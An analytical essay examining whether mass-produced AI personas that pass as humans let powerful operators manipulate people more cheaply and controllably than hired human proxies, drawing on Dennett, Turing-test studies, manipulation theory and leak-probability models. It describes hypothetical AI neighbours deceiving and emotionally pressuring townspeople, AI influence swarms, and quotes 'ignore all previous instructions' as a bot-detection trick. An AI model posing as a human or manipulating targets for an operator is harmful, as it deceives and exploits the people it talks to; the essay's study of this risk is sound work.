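# Mass-Produced Artificial Persons as Instruments of Manipulation, Compared with Human Proxies

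## The claim, where it comes from and what its terms mean

An artificial person is an AI agent that presents itself as a particular human being and can be mistaken for one. It may have a name, a photograph, a job and a memory of earlier conversations. The term implies nothing about consciousness or rights. Since about 2020, several philosophers and researchers have warned that such agents will make it much easier for powerful people and organisations to manipulate everyone else. The powerful have always been able to get other people to persuade for them, for example by paying online commenters or pressuring employees. One version of the warning is that artificial persons would do the same work in far greater numbers and with less risk of disobedience or betrayal.

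The operator is the person or organisation that directs the work, and a target is anyone the operator wants to influence. A human proxy is someone who works on targets on the operator's behalf, whether for pay, out of conviction or under threat. An artificial person passes when the people it deals with take it for a human. Passing depends on the channel and the length of time, so an agent that passes in a week of text messages might not pass in a video call. Scale is how many targets an operator can deal with individually, for how long and at what cost. Control is how closely the proxies, human or artificial, do what the operator wants, including keeping the operator's identity secret. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that bypasses or exploits people's judgement instead of giving them reasons. An influence operation is a coordinated and usually covert effort to change what a public believes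 or does.

### Schneier's personas and Dennett's counterfeit people

The security technologist Bruce Schneier gave an early version of the warning in *Artificial Personas and Public Discourse* (2020). He saw programs that write fluent text converging with social media bots, which had begun to have names, biographies and photographs and to post only occasionally, as people do. In 2017 the US communications regulator received 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality. Perhaps half were fake, and the fakes were crude, with 1.3 million coming from a single template. Soon afterwards a Harvard student, Max Weiss, used a text generator to write 1,000 different comments on a question about Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Officials accepted them as genuine until Weiss told them otherwise. Schneier expected millions of personas to come next,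 arguing around the clock and drowning out human debate.

He thought that foreign governments, domestic groups and candidates might all run such personas, and that most likely everybody would, not only the powerful. The harm he had in mind was that the personas would add noise to a debate, and he did not think they would necessarily tilt it towards one side.

The main source of the argument is *The Problem With Counterfeit People* (2023), an essay in The Atlantic by Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), a philosopher at Tufts University known for his work on consciousness. Dennett uses "counterfeit person" to mean an artificial person that passes as a real one. The legal philosopher John Danaher, in *Do Counterfeit Digital People Threaten the Cognitive Elite?* (2024), suggests that a personal experience may have influenced the essay. Anna Strasser and Eric Schwitzgebel had trained a chatbot on Dennett's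 writings and asked both it and Dennett ten philosophical questions. Experts on his work could tell his answers from the chatbot's more often than chance would predict, but the chatbot sometimes fooled them.

Dennett begins his essay by saying that societies have always punished counterfeiters of money harshly because forged money undermines the trust on which society depends. He had already told New York magazine that counterfeiting people is at least as serious, a remark that *Artificial intelligence is algorithmic mimicry* (2023) quotes with approval. In the essay he goes further and calls counterfeit people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history".

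He then explains that people fall for them because humans readily adopt what he calls the intentional stance, which means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires. Anything that talks sensibly sets this off, and even experts find it hard to resist. Fakes would damage trust even if people learned reliable ways of exposing them, because friends and relatives would then have to test one another with trick questions whenever they talked online. In a Tufts Now interview, *Daniel Dennett's Been Thinking About Thinking—and AI* (2023), Dennett ranked this loss of trust above the threat to jobs and the effect on warfare. *Unsettled Law* (2024) shows why such damage would be awkward for courts, since it could build up slowly without any single concrete harm for which somebody might sue.

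Dennett holds that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed. In his view, counterfeit people would let the most powerful individuals, corporations and governments control what everyone else pays attention to, largely by exploiting fear and anxiety. The fakes might persuade citizens to support policies that make them even easier to manipulate, creating a self-reinforcing cycle, or citizens might stop paying attention and become passive. In either case, citizens would not be giving informed consent to how they are governed.

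Dennett also argues that counterfeit people will evolve, because software copies itself accurately but with some variation, and that the fittest will multiply whether or not anyone wants them to. In the Tufts interview he compared them to feral animals and agreed with the interviewer that the destruction of trust would be an unintended consequence.

This is hard to reconcile with the political step. Programs that spread by natural selection need not serve a government or a corporation, whereas an instrument of the powerful has to do roughly what they want. Both dangers could be real, but evidence for one can count against the other. The argument about artificial persons as instruments concerns the political step, not the evolutionary one. Dennett wanted to address both dangers through law, with watermarks, strict liability and severe penalties.

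### What survives the criticism

Danaher first reads Dennett's essay as a simple analogy, in which states should punish making counterfeit people because they should punish counterfeiting money and the two are relevantly similar. He rejects this reading because Dennett moves from trust to freedom and then to civilisation as a whole. In his own reconstruction, the law should ban and severely punish whatever risks destroying democracy or freedom, and counterfeit people risk destroying both. The argument depends mostly on the second claim, which Danaher traces to several linked considerations. Counterfeit people exploit the intentional stance, and their spread breeds mistrust. Large technology companies own the means of making them and can use them to misinform. People who cannot keep up with the checking may disengage, and democracy needs engaged citizens. Danaher presents this as a sequence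 of thoughts and does not claim that it is a valid deduction.

Eric Schliesser, a former student of Dennett's who had commented on a draft of the essay, gives a second reconstruction in *Counterfeit digital persons* (2023). He reads the essay as a "road to serfdom" thesis, a label he takes from Friedrich Hayek. In such a thesis, decision-makers bring about an outcome that they do not intend but that a suitable observer can foresee, and the outcome takes away people's political and economic freedom within an ordinary lifetime. Schliesser adds that fear of deception may lead governments to overreact and build a surveillance society, a risk that Dennett leaves out.

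Schliesser also doubts two of Dennett's supporting arguments. He points out that counterfeit money mainly hurt the sovereign, who lost a means of power, and that the death penalty for forgery disappeared as power passed to parliaments in the nineteenth century. Tim Worstall, a reader of his post, distinguished coins of base metal, which destroy confidence, from coins of good metal struck outside the royal mint, which only cost the king revenue. Danaher builds on this and wonders whether part of the alarm about counterfeit people comes from educated professionals who stand to lose an advantage. Schliesser also thinks that no large democracy has ever had informed consent. In his view, parties, the press, interest groups and officials make up for what voters do not know, and people were already complaining a century ago that the powerful controlled public attention.

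If these objections are right, the argument loses little by dropping the comparison with money, because its claims about manipulation don't depend on it. Giving up informed consent weakens the prediction that democracy will collapse, but someone tricked by a false friend has a complaint under any theory of democracy. The objection that powerful people already control attention is more serious. Another of Schliesser's readers, signing as Alex SL, put it bluntly by asking what AI adds beyond making fraud slightly more efficient, given that human fraudsters already deceive lonely people on dating apps.

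Danaher answers that powerful actors can already raise "armies" of real people to manipulate others, but that AI adds "greater control and scalability". He spends only a few sentences on this and gives no evidence for it. It is still the most promising form of Dennett's worry, because researchers can look for the difference it describes. Danaher doubts, however, that the threat to freedom comes mainly from the person-like properties of AI, since many other kinds of AI system could be used to manipulate and exploit.

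Others have made similar claims with less attention to human proxies. One is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose warnings in The Economist are a source for Dennett's essay. Harari told a UN summit in Geneva that social media might soon hold millions or billions of bots producing content tailored to each user's personality and life history (Fortune, *Tech execs should face 20 years in jail*, 2023). In *What Happens When the Bots (and AI) Compete for Your Love?* (2024), he wrote that bots can "mass-produce intimacy" and that creating fake humans was impossible before AI. That overlooks people paid to use false names, whom artificial persons have to outperform.

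In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) describe groups of AI agents that keep persistent identities and memories, coordinate while varying their tone, adapt to responses as they arrive, and work across platforms with little human oversight. They argue that a single adversary could run thousands of these personas. They contrast this with the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation behind a covert Twitter campaign in 2016, which they use to illustrate the limits on cost, pace and experimentation when humans do the work.

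Most of this is a forecast. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, report no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms conducting influence operations at scale. They set out a ladder of four levels:

- people use AI to write, translate or vary political messages;
- people direct a set of synthetic personas with distinct identities;
- agents adapt messages and coordinate across accounts with less supervision;
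- agents revise the campaign's intermediate objectives themselves.

They call the top level speculative and expect mixtures of human and artificial work to come first. An operator who moves up the levels needs fewer staff but leaves more decisions to the agents, so operating at a larger scale may mean having less control.

### The argument in six premises

Taken together, these sources yield the following argument.

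1. Artificial agents can pass as people, in the channels that people ordinarily use and for long enough to matter.
2. Influence that an operator exerts through them can be manipulative and can harm the targets.
3. An operator can multiply artificial persons in a way that nobody can multiply human proxies.
4. Artificial persons do what the operator wants more reliably than human proxies do, and keep the operator's secrets better.
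5. Enough targets change what they believe or do for the operator to get what it is after.
6. The advantage goes mainly to those who already have power.

The conclusion is that artificial persons let powerful actors manipulate and exploit others on a larger scale, and with more control, than they could with human proxies.

None of these authors sets out all six premises together. Dennett asserts that counterfeit people can pass and that the powerful will profit from them, and Danaher adds the premises about numbers and obedience. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, connects experimental results on passing to Dennett's worry. Jones and Bergen expect interactions with counterfeit people to give whoever controls the counterfeit people power over users' opinions and behaviour. The premise about effect gets the least attention and is easy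 to assume without argument, but a million convincing agents would be a waste of money if nobody heeded them. The premise about power can fail even if the others hold. If Schneier was right that everybody will run artificial personas, manipulation might increase greatly without especially benefiting the powerful.

The argument comes with an independence thesis, that its conclusion does not depend on moral status. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. Danaher comes close to this thesis when he answers the objection that Dennett's own philosophy of mind leaves no room for calling AI people counterfeit. He writes that even if AI people were equivalent to human people in every important respect, some of Dennett's concerns would remain, because people already fear armies of real humans in powerful hands. Hired humans have full moral status,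 and a hired false friend can still manipulate somebody. The independence thesis is a little stronger than Danaher's claim, because it implies that equivalence would make no difference to the concern about manipulation, not only that some concerns would remain.

### A town of 20,000

In an invented example, a company wants the 20,000 adults of a town to drop a pollution claim. It could hire 1,000 people to pose as neighbours, each of whom befriends 20 residents and gradually persuades them. Alternatively, five employees could run artificial neighbours. If each of these also befriends 20 residents, the company needs 1,000 of them, or 200 per employee. It could also give every resident their own artificial neighbour, which would take 4,000 per employee, or five who appear not to know one another, which would take 20,000 per employee.

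The company would have to trust 1,000 hired neighbours, who all know something of the plan and may talk, slack off or come to sympathise with the residents. If it used artificial neighbours instead, it would have to trust five employees and the firm that supplies the AI model. Five people may not be able to keep 1,000 artificial neighbours to the plan across 20,000 friendships, and the residents may not change their minds for either sort of neighbour.

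The artificial neighbours cannot visit residents in person. A reader of Schliesser's post made a similar point about school boards, writing that a counterfeit person can argue online for weeks but will not turn up to the meeting. Another reader replied that school boards had moved to video calls during the Covid-19 pandemic. How much this limitation matters in the town depends largely on whether residents expect to meet the people who advise them.

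The company might also mix the two methods, as Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues would predict. It could pay 20 well-known locals and let software draft their messages and keep up their correspondence. The company would then have people to attend the town meeting in person, but any of the 20 could reveal the arrangement to a newspaper.

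## When influence is manipulation, and what passing as a person adds

Suppose one of the company's artificial neighbours, called Ruth, has been messaging a widower in the town for six weeks. It might tell him, truthfully, that lawyers will take 40 per cent of any payout. It might send him only the studies that found no harm from the pollution. Or it might tell him that going ahead with a claim would break Ruth's heart, because Ruth's son works at the plant. The message about lawyers gives him a reason. Most people would call the other two manipulative, though philosophers disagree about what makes them so.

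### What counts as manipulation

On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's ability to reason. This fits the message about the heartbroken mother, which works on the widower's sympathy. It doesn't fit the selected studies, because he reasons about them well and goes wrong only because somebody else chose his evidence. The account also covers too much, since a cheerful tone or a pleasant photograph influences people without giving them reasons, and few would say that either wrongs anyone.

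The philosopher Robert Noggle argues instead that manipulation is a kind of trickery, in which the manipulator tries to put the target into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to its object. This explains well why the selected studies are manipulative, and the story about the nonexistent son also counts as manipulation. The view applies less easily to pressure that the target recognises. If a real neighbour with a real son sent the same message, the widower's beliefs would be true and his sympathy reasonable, yet he might still feel that she was trying to pressure him.

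Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence on people's decisions that exploits weaknesses in how they decide. By this definition, the widower's whole friendship with Ruth is suspect, because he doesn't know that a company is steering it. Claire Benn and Seth Lazar say the influence need not be hidden. A casino that hides its clocks manipulates by concealment, but many human weaknesses operate even when people know that someone is exploiting them. The widower might recognise a guilt trip and give in anyway. Benn and Lazar count influence as manipulative whenever it changes a person's behaviour by undermining that person's power to choose in ways that advance his or her own goals, though they don't claim that this covers every case of manipulation.

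In *Captive Minds*, the Israeli philosophers Avishai Margalit and Assaf Sharon make deception even less central to manipulation. Michael Ignatieff explains in *Mass manipulation* (Dublin Review of Books, 2026) that they define it as "noncoercive compulsion", or dominating somebody's will without force. Lovers can seduce each other without lying, for example. People are vulnerable to manipulation because they depend on others for much of what they know and have limited insight into and control over their own emotions. Iago exploits both weaknesses until Othello depends on him completely.

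A six-week friendship fits this definition much better than a single message. Someone who signs a petition after reading one misleading post has made a mistake but is hardly under another person's control. Margalit and Sharon admit that the line between ordinary social influence and domination is hard to draw, but they think we can all recognise a point at which we are under someone's control and must decide whether to resist. That is less reassuring when the controller is hidden, because the widower might notice that he relies too much on Ruth but cannot notice that he relies on the company.

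Under each account, Ruth could do something that counts as manipulation, so the second premise does not depend on which account is right. The premise also requires harm, and the widower is harmed if he gives up a valid claim.

### Small effects on many people

Benn and Lazar distinguish two ways of criticising a social practice. An interactional critique concerns what one party does to another, and is based on claims each individual has regardless of what the rest of society decides. A structural critique concerns the arrangement that many interactions create together, including who ends up with power, knowledge and resources. It also covers effects that are trivial for each person but large in total.

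They write about targeted advertising and recommendation systems, and find any one person's complaint fairly weak because a targeted advertisement seldom changes anybody's mind. They use "stochastic manipulation" for attempts that will probably fail with any given person but succeed often enough to move a group. If artificial neighbours made each of the 20,000 residents two percentage points more likely to drop the pollution claim, about 400 more would drop it. None of the 400 could prove that an artificial neighbour had made the difference, but their absence from the claim might let the company settle cheaply.

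Benn and Lazar argue that stochastic manipulation does not gravely wrong the individuals it targets. Suppose a manipulator makes 25 attempts, each unlikely to succeed, and one works. The 24 people who resisted have only weak complaints. An unlikely attempt that succeeds is somewhat worse than one that fails, but not enormously worse, so the remaining person's complaint must also be weaker than that of someone the manipulator was almost certain to sway. Benn and Lazar see the central problem as the power that a few people gain over whole populations.

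This reasoning applies better to advertisements than to artificial friends. A failed advertisement wastes a few seconds of its viewer's time. If Ruth fails to change the widower's mind, the company has still deceived him for six weeks about whom he was confiding in, and that deception was always likely to succeed. By mass-producing artificial friends, the company can therefore seriously wrong thousands of individuals, as well as gain power over the town.

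Artificial persons can do some damage without successfully manipulating anyone. Benn and Lazar ask us to imagine that some fellow citizens might be Cylons, robots that look exactly like humans and that a central controller can reprogram at any time. The suspicion could ruin public debate even if nobody knew how many Cylons there were. Benn and Lazar were drawing a comparison with people whose opinions had been shaped by targeted content, but artificial persons bring it much closer to a literal description. Residents who unmask one hired false friend have reason to distrust that person and perhaps the company, but finding 1,000 artificial neighbours would give them reason to distrust everyone in town whom they know only online.

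### Three wrongs and four hard cases

The company can wrong the widower in three ways. It can lie to him about Ruth being human, manipulate him through what Ruth writes, and exploit the trust the lie has won. Benn and Lazar define exploitation as deliberately using an advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get someone to accept terms they would otherwise refuse. The company would do this if Ruth asked the widower to sign away his claim as a favour between friends.

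The three usually occur together, but an honest argument from an undisclosed bot may involve only the lie. Suppose the bot posts a sound case against the pollution claim, with sources. Readers who check the sources lose little by not knowing who wrote the post. Not knowing matters more if the bot adds that it is a mother of two who lives beside the plant, because readers will then treat the post partly as testimony, which is only as reliable as the witness. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, point out that a language model reviewing a restaurant has no taste buds. Neighbours often talk about their experiences, so an operator who wants a bot to pass as a neighbour will have to invent many experiences for it.

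A companion app that openly identifies itself as AI may still manipulate a lonely user, for instance by pleading with them to stay whenever they try to log off. Under Margalit and Sharon's definition, this can count as manipulation if the user comes under the app's control. It is harder to classify as manipulation under the hidden-influence account unless the company also conceals the tactic. Burtell and Woodside imagine a virtual romantic partner that recommends a restaurant because the restaurant has paid for the mention, or that casts doubt on one candidate after a televised debate. They cite a user of Replika, a companion chatbot, who described it as a "wife kind of thing". Manipulation through a relationship therefore does not require passing as human, and a ban on pretending to be human would not remove this danger.

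Suppose the company pays a local woman to speak against the claim, and she sincerely believes that it would ruin the town. If she doesn't disclose the payment, her listeners lack a fact that would affect how far they trust her. Much of what is wrong with an undisclosed bot is that it hides the operator, and human proxies can do that too. But her neighbours can still learn something from her conviction, because she could have turned the job down, whereas they can learn from Ruth's apparent conviction only what the company wanted someone to say.

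Passing matters most when 1,000 artificial neighbours say nothing false about the pollution but together fake a majority. Suppose 600 real residents discuss the claim on a town forum and 200 of them, a third, oppose it. Once the artificial neighbours join, 1,200 of 1,600 participants, or three quarters, oppose it. Readers could check every factual statement and still come away with a false belief about what the town thinks. No single conversation contains the deception, and it would fail if the accounts disclosed that they were artificial. Burtell and Woodside warn that people already misjudge how common opinions are and tend to conform to those around them, so a false picture of the majority can change real views. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) asked participants to pick the human discussion from pairs of Reddit discussions, one human and one AI-generated, and concluded that language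 models can generate realistic discussions among several users.

### How well AI agents pass

Most experiments on whether individual agents can pass as people are based on a proposal Alan Turing made in 1950. In the standard version, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time and decides which is the person. If judges do no better than guessing, the machine passes. Jones and Bergen used this three-party design in experiments they first reported in 2025, and their *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) adds a longer replication.

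Jones and Bergen recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They analysed 1,023 games, each lasting up to five minutes. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, rather than the real person, as the human 73 per cent of the time, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56 per cent of the time. To check that the judges were paying attention, Jones and Bergen also entered ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, which won 23 per cent of its games.

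The two language models did this well only when instructed to play an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With a plainer prompt, in which they were told that they were in a Turing test and should convince the judge that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36 per cent of games and LLaMa 38 per cent. The need for a persona prompt does little to protect targets, because an operator can write one in minutes. But it helps explain how a machine could seem more human than a human. Judges compare each witness with their own idea of how people and machines write, and Jones and Bergen suggest that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had played a slangy 19-year-old.

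In the replication, every game ran for 15 minutes, and the median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. Judges picked GPT-5 as the human in 59 per cent of games, LLaMa in 56 per cent and ELIZA in 17 per cent. Neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots made judges reliably more accurate. They did best when they typed nonsense or commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", which few people would do when meeting someone new. Small talk was the most common approach, and questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful.

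The judges knew that one of the two was a machine and could compare it with a real person. The widower has neither advantage, so in these respects passing as a person is harder in the test than in ordinary life. The test is easier in another way, because a model has far fewer chances to contradict itself in a 15-minute chat than in a six-week friendship.

The result also holds outside American English. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected ChatGPT 5.2 to fail in Finnish, because models have seen less Finnish text and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the written language. They gave the model the same instructions as human participants and let it write its own role prompt. Games took 30 to 100 minutes, though judges usually asked only about five questions. Of 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. With so few verdicts, judges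 may still have had a modest ability to tell the difference, but their judgements on individual answers were just as evenly split, with 66 right and 70 wrong. Judges who relied on language did worst, often because they took colloquial Finnish as proof of a human author.

Impersonating a particular person to people who know them is harder. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, built a system to imitate one co-author from ten years of private messages. When the system and a friend both posed as the co-author, judges who knew the co-author picked the system in 7 of 10 rounds. When the system competed against the real co-author, the judges picked the co-author in 13 of 20. Either result could easily be due to chance. The game also gave players a topic to discuss, to keep judges from asking questions such as what birthday present they had given the co-author. An operator who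 invents a neighbour avoids most of this difficulty, because there is no real person to compare the neighbour with.

Evidence on speech is mixed. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Machine?*, recorded people talking to nine voice systems and played the dialogues to 397 listeners. Listeners judged the systems to be human 7 to 31 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for real people speaking English and 70 per cent for real people speaking Chinese. The systems followed the conversation well, but their rhythm was mechanical and they expressed emotion weakly. Listeners who knew AI well were right 79 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for those who did not. The judgements date from September 2025 or earlier, so newer systems may do better.

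Scripted speech is much easier to fake. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues played 22 people short openings of scam calls, half read by humans and half by synthetic voices. The listeners were right only 37.5 per cent of the time, worse than guessing. The study used two human speakers and two synthetic voices, so the result may partly reflect those particular voices. The scripts also included hesitations, which may have made the human readers sound artificial. A voice message from Ruth would probably convince the widower, but a long phone call would be riskier.

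AI agents were least convincing as people on live video. Barrington, Bohacek and Farid (2026), in *The DeepSpeak-Agentic Dataset*, put 200 paid participants into video calls with AI agents instructed to present themselves as human. Nobody had told the participants to expect AI. Afterwards, 80.5 per cent said they had realised within 10 seconds that they were talking to an AI, and only 1 per cent said they never had. The researchers asked how long it had taken them to realise, which revealed that the agent was an AI and may have led people to overstate how quickly they noticed. Still, the agents took 3.8 seconds on average to reply, compared with about a quarter of a second between people, and participants complained most about unnatural movement and tone of voice.

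The first premise therefore holds for text conversations of up to about an hour and for short voice recordings. It had not been shown for open-ended phone calls by late 2025, and it failed for most video calls in 2026.

### Advantages over a human persuader

An AI agent that passes as a person might be no better at manipulation than a person using a false name. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, lists seven asymmetries between a conversational AI agent and the human it talks to, and argues that several have no equivalent between humans, but reports no experiments comparing AI agents with human manipulators. A fair comparison would be with a dishonest human proxy who has done some preparation, and such a proxy can match much of the list.

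| Asymmetry | What the agent has | What a human proxy can match |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | A detailed profile of the target, who knows nothing true about the agent | A fraudster with a file and a false name has the same |
| Emotional | A reading of the target's feelings, and displays of emotion chosen for effect | Good liars do this, though their own feelings may show |
| Continuity | A record of what has worked on the target, under any number of identities | A team can share notes, at the cost of staff time |
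| Information | A vast stock of facts to draw on | A proxy can look facts up or ask an AI assistant |
| Strategic | Training in sales, negotiation and psychology | Sales staff train in these too, though less broadly |
| Intelligence | Better reasoning and planning than the target's | A proxy can let an AI system plan the conversation |
| Authority | Deference from people who think AI is cleverer than they are | Posing as an expert wins similar deference |

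The authority asymmetry does not belong in the argument about artificial persons. People can defer to an agent because it is AI only if they know it is AI, and then it is not passing as a person. An operator therefore has to choose between the authority of a machine and the trust people give a neighbour.

AI offers advantages in information, strategy and intelligence, but an operator can get much of the same benefit by giving human proxies an AI assistant. These advantages also do not necessarily make an agent more persuasive. Rosenberg's example of strategic skill is a program that learned to bluff at the board game Stratego, which is a very different task from talking a widower out of a lawsuit. *Cloning a Conversational Voice AI Agent from Call Recording Datasets for Telesales* (2025) reports blind tests in which an AI telephone sales agent came close to human staff on the routine parts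 of a call but did worse at persuading customers and answering their objections.

Continuity is a more substantial difference. If the widower grows tired of Ruth, the company can introduce an apparently unrelated neighbour called Martin, with full knowledge of what irritated the widower about Ruth. A human team could do this for a few important targets, but for 20,000 residents somebody would have to read weeks of messages about each one before starting again. Burtell and Woodside add that an AI system does not tire, can draft many replies and send the one most likely to persuade, and can make contact as often as suits the purpose. An employer can overcome human fatigue with shifts and can pay for several drafts, so these are mostly savings in labour, which matter far more across a town than in one conversation.

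Burtell and Woodside also give reasons why AI might persuade less well than people do. It has no body or first-hand experience, and many people distrust it. Passing as a person removes the distrust as long as the secret holds. The lack of experience remains a risk, because a resident might ask Ruth which shop on the high street closed last month. Jones and Bergen's students could ask similar questions about campus slang and places to have lunch. GPT-4.5 had the current list of psychology courses in its prompt, and the students still chose it over a fellow student as the human in 69 per cent of games.

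## How human proxies limit the people who use them

The more trouble human workers are, the more an operator gains by needing fewer of them. Wages are only part of that trouble, because workers are also hard to monitor. Suppose the company hires Carol to do Ruth's job and gives her 20 residents to befriend, including the widower. If he keeps his claim, the company can't easily tell whether she tried hard and failed or grew fond of him and told him over coffee to hold out. It could pay someone to read every message she sends, but it still wouldn't know what she said to him in person.

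Economists call this the principal-agent problem. A principal, here the company, hires an agent to act on its behalf, but the two want different things, and the agent knows more about his or her own character and effort than the principal does. In *Theory of the Firm* (1976), Michael Jensen and William Meckling divided the resulting cost into what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on reassuring the principal, and the loss that remains because the work still departs from what the principal wanted.

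An operator can try to shrink that loss by choosing proxies carefully, but it is hard to advertise a secret job or ask for references. The company could pay Carol for results, but residents drop claims for many reasons, so her pay would depend largely on luck. She would also be tempted to promise residents things that the company does not intend to provide. If the company pays her by the message instead, she will send a lot of messages, whether or not they persuade anyone.

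### What a proxy charges

The lowest wage a proxy will accept can be written as w = e + m + r, where e compensates for effort, including whatever the person could have earned elsewhere, m for moral discomfort, and r for personal risk, such as prosecution or disgrace.

People who believe in the cause may feel no discomfort, and if they enjoy the work, m is negative. In *Online Influence Campaigns*, Musulan, Xia and colleagues (2025) count volunteers, youth groups and social media influencers, as well as governments, parties and private contractors, among those who run manipulative campaigns online. A nationalist government can recruit believers cheaply. A company trying to escape a pollution claim probably can't, and has to pay for m in full.

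The wage bill then grows faster than the number of proxies. Suppose 1,000 people would consider the job, and each wants $1,500 a month for the effort and $200 for the risk. They also want something for moral discomfort, spread evenly from almost nothing for the least scrupulous to $600 for the most. To fill 100 posts, the company has to offer $1,760, because the hundredth least scrupulous person wants $60 for moral discomfort. To fill all 1,000, it has to offer $2,300. It pays everyone the same because it cannot tell who would have accepted less. Hiring ten times as many proxies therefore multiplies the monthly bill by about 13, from $176,000 to $2.3 million.

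Proxies also need supervision. If one person can oversee ten, 1,000 proxies need 100 supervisors, ten managers and a director, and all 111 of them know more about the plan than Carol does. The payment for risk is also likely to rise with the number of recruits, because each one depends on the silence of all the others.

### The chance that somebody talks

If each insider has a 1 per cent chance of revealing the secret in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N insiders reveals it that year is 1 − 0.99^N. That is about 5 per cent for the five employees who could run the artificial neighbours, 50 per cent for 69 insiders, 63 per cent for 100, and over 99.99 per cent for 1,000 hired neighbours.

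It is a strong assumption that insiders decide independently whether to talk, since workmates share grievances and watch one another. Suppose that in nine years out of ten insiders are content and each has only a 0.1 per cent chance of talking, but in the tenth year the company misses a payday and the chance rises to 9.1 per cent. The average is still 1 per cent, but the yearly chance of at least one leak among 1,000 people, averaged over the ten years, falls to 67 per cent, because many of the leaks now happen in the same bad year, when one would have been enough.

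The figure of 1 per cent is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. The physicist David Robert Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to estimate the real figure from three scandals that insiders exposed: PRISM, the US surveillance programme Edward Snowden revealed; the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis; and unsound forensic work at the FBI. Grimes assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of getting out by the time it did, and spread that chance over everyone who might have known.

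For PRISM he counted 30,000 people over 6 years, for Tuskegee 6,700 over 25 years, and for the FBI 500 over 6 years. The yearly chance per person is about 0.0004 per cent in the first two cases and 0.0245 per cent in the FBI case. Even the FBI figure is a fortieth of the one in the town example.

Kurtis Hagen's *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022) criticises these estimates for two errors with opposite effects. Grimes sampled only secrets that came out, which makes people look more likely to leak than they are, but he also counted whole staffs as insiders, which makes them look less likely to. The second error may be very large. Grimes reports that only 28 FBI examiners specialised in comparing hairs, the best-known part of the scandal. If his method counts those 28 instead of 500 staff, the yearly chance rises to 0.44 per cent, not far from 1 per cent.

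| Yearly chance that an insider talks | 5 insiders | 100 insiders | 1,000 insiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (town example) | 5% | 63% | over 99.99% |
| 1% on average, but much higher in one bad year out of ten | 4% | 19% | 67% |
| 0.44% (FBI, counting 28 examiners) | 2% | 35% | 99% |
| 0.0245% (FBI, counting 500 staff) | 0.1% | 2% | 22% |
| 0.0004% (PRISM, counting 30,000 staff) | 0.002% | 0.04% | 0.4% |

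The table applies the town formula throughout. Grimes's own model starts from the same expression but treats the result as a yearly rate, which caps the chance of exposure in the first year at 63 per cent however many people know. By his reckoning, if 714,000 drug-company employees were hiding a cure for cancer, the chance of exposure would reach 95 per cent after 3.17 years. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, worked in weeks with nearly the same leak rate, and found that the chance would reach 95 per cent after 45 weeks for 887,000 drug-company employees. Most of that difference comes from the change of unit, not from the larger staff.

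In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, nmrqip (2016) pointed out another mistake in the 2016 paper: its model goes wrong when the number of insiders changes over time. Grimes (2016) fixed this in *Correction*, and his results for groups of constant size stand. In the same comment thread as nmrqip, Martin Robbins rightly objected that nobody can derive a general leak rate from three cases when one is more than 50 times the others. The comparison between group sizes still holds, because at any given leak rate, 1,000 insiders are much more likely to produce a leak than five.

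Hagen also discusses an objection by the philosopher M Dentith, who notes that none of the three whistleblowers had taken part in the deception he exposed; they worked nearby and found out. The company in the town would therefore have to worry about its payroll clerk as well as its hired neighbours. Dentith adds that many participants in a conspiracy know little about it, which helps the operator. If Carol believes she is working for a residents' association, she can reveal that someone paid her to make friends, but not who did or why.

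A secret may also need to last only a short time. The company has to keep quiet only until the residents have signed away their claims, and Hagen argues that many conspiracies succeed this way before anyone exposes them. In a six-week campaign with 1,000 insiders, the chance of a leak is 69 per cent if each insider has a 1 per cent chance of leaking per year, but only 3 per cent at the higher of Grimes's two rates.

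### Two workforces that write for governments

Hiring people to influence others online is an established business. Musulan and colleagues cite a survey that traced contracts worth about $60 million between private firms and political clients from 2009 to 2020, and the true total is probably higher.

The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg illustrates the principal-agent problem. Adrian Chen, in *The Agency* (New York Times Magazine, 2015), put its staff at about 400. One of them, Lyudmila Savchuk, earned 41,000 roubles a month, then about $777. On each shift she had to write five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments on her colleagues' posts. Managers can easily count such comments, but the comments may not persuade anybody.

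Savchuk took the job to expose the agency. She stayed for about two months, copied documents and gave them to journalists. Other former employees also talked to the press. Savchuk was never loyal, so the agency's mistake was hiring her. An employer that needs hundreds of writers will find it hard to keep such people out.

Exposure did not stop the agency. According to a 2018 US indictment, more than 80 employees were working on its American operation by July 2016, over a year after Savchuk's disclosures. By September 2016, the wider project that included the agency had a monthly budget of more than $1.25 million. Russians and foreign journalists learned from the leaks what the agency was, but American readers still did not know which accounts belonged to it, and its work depended on keeping that secret.

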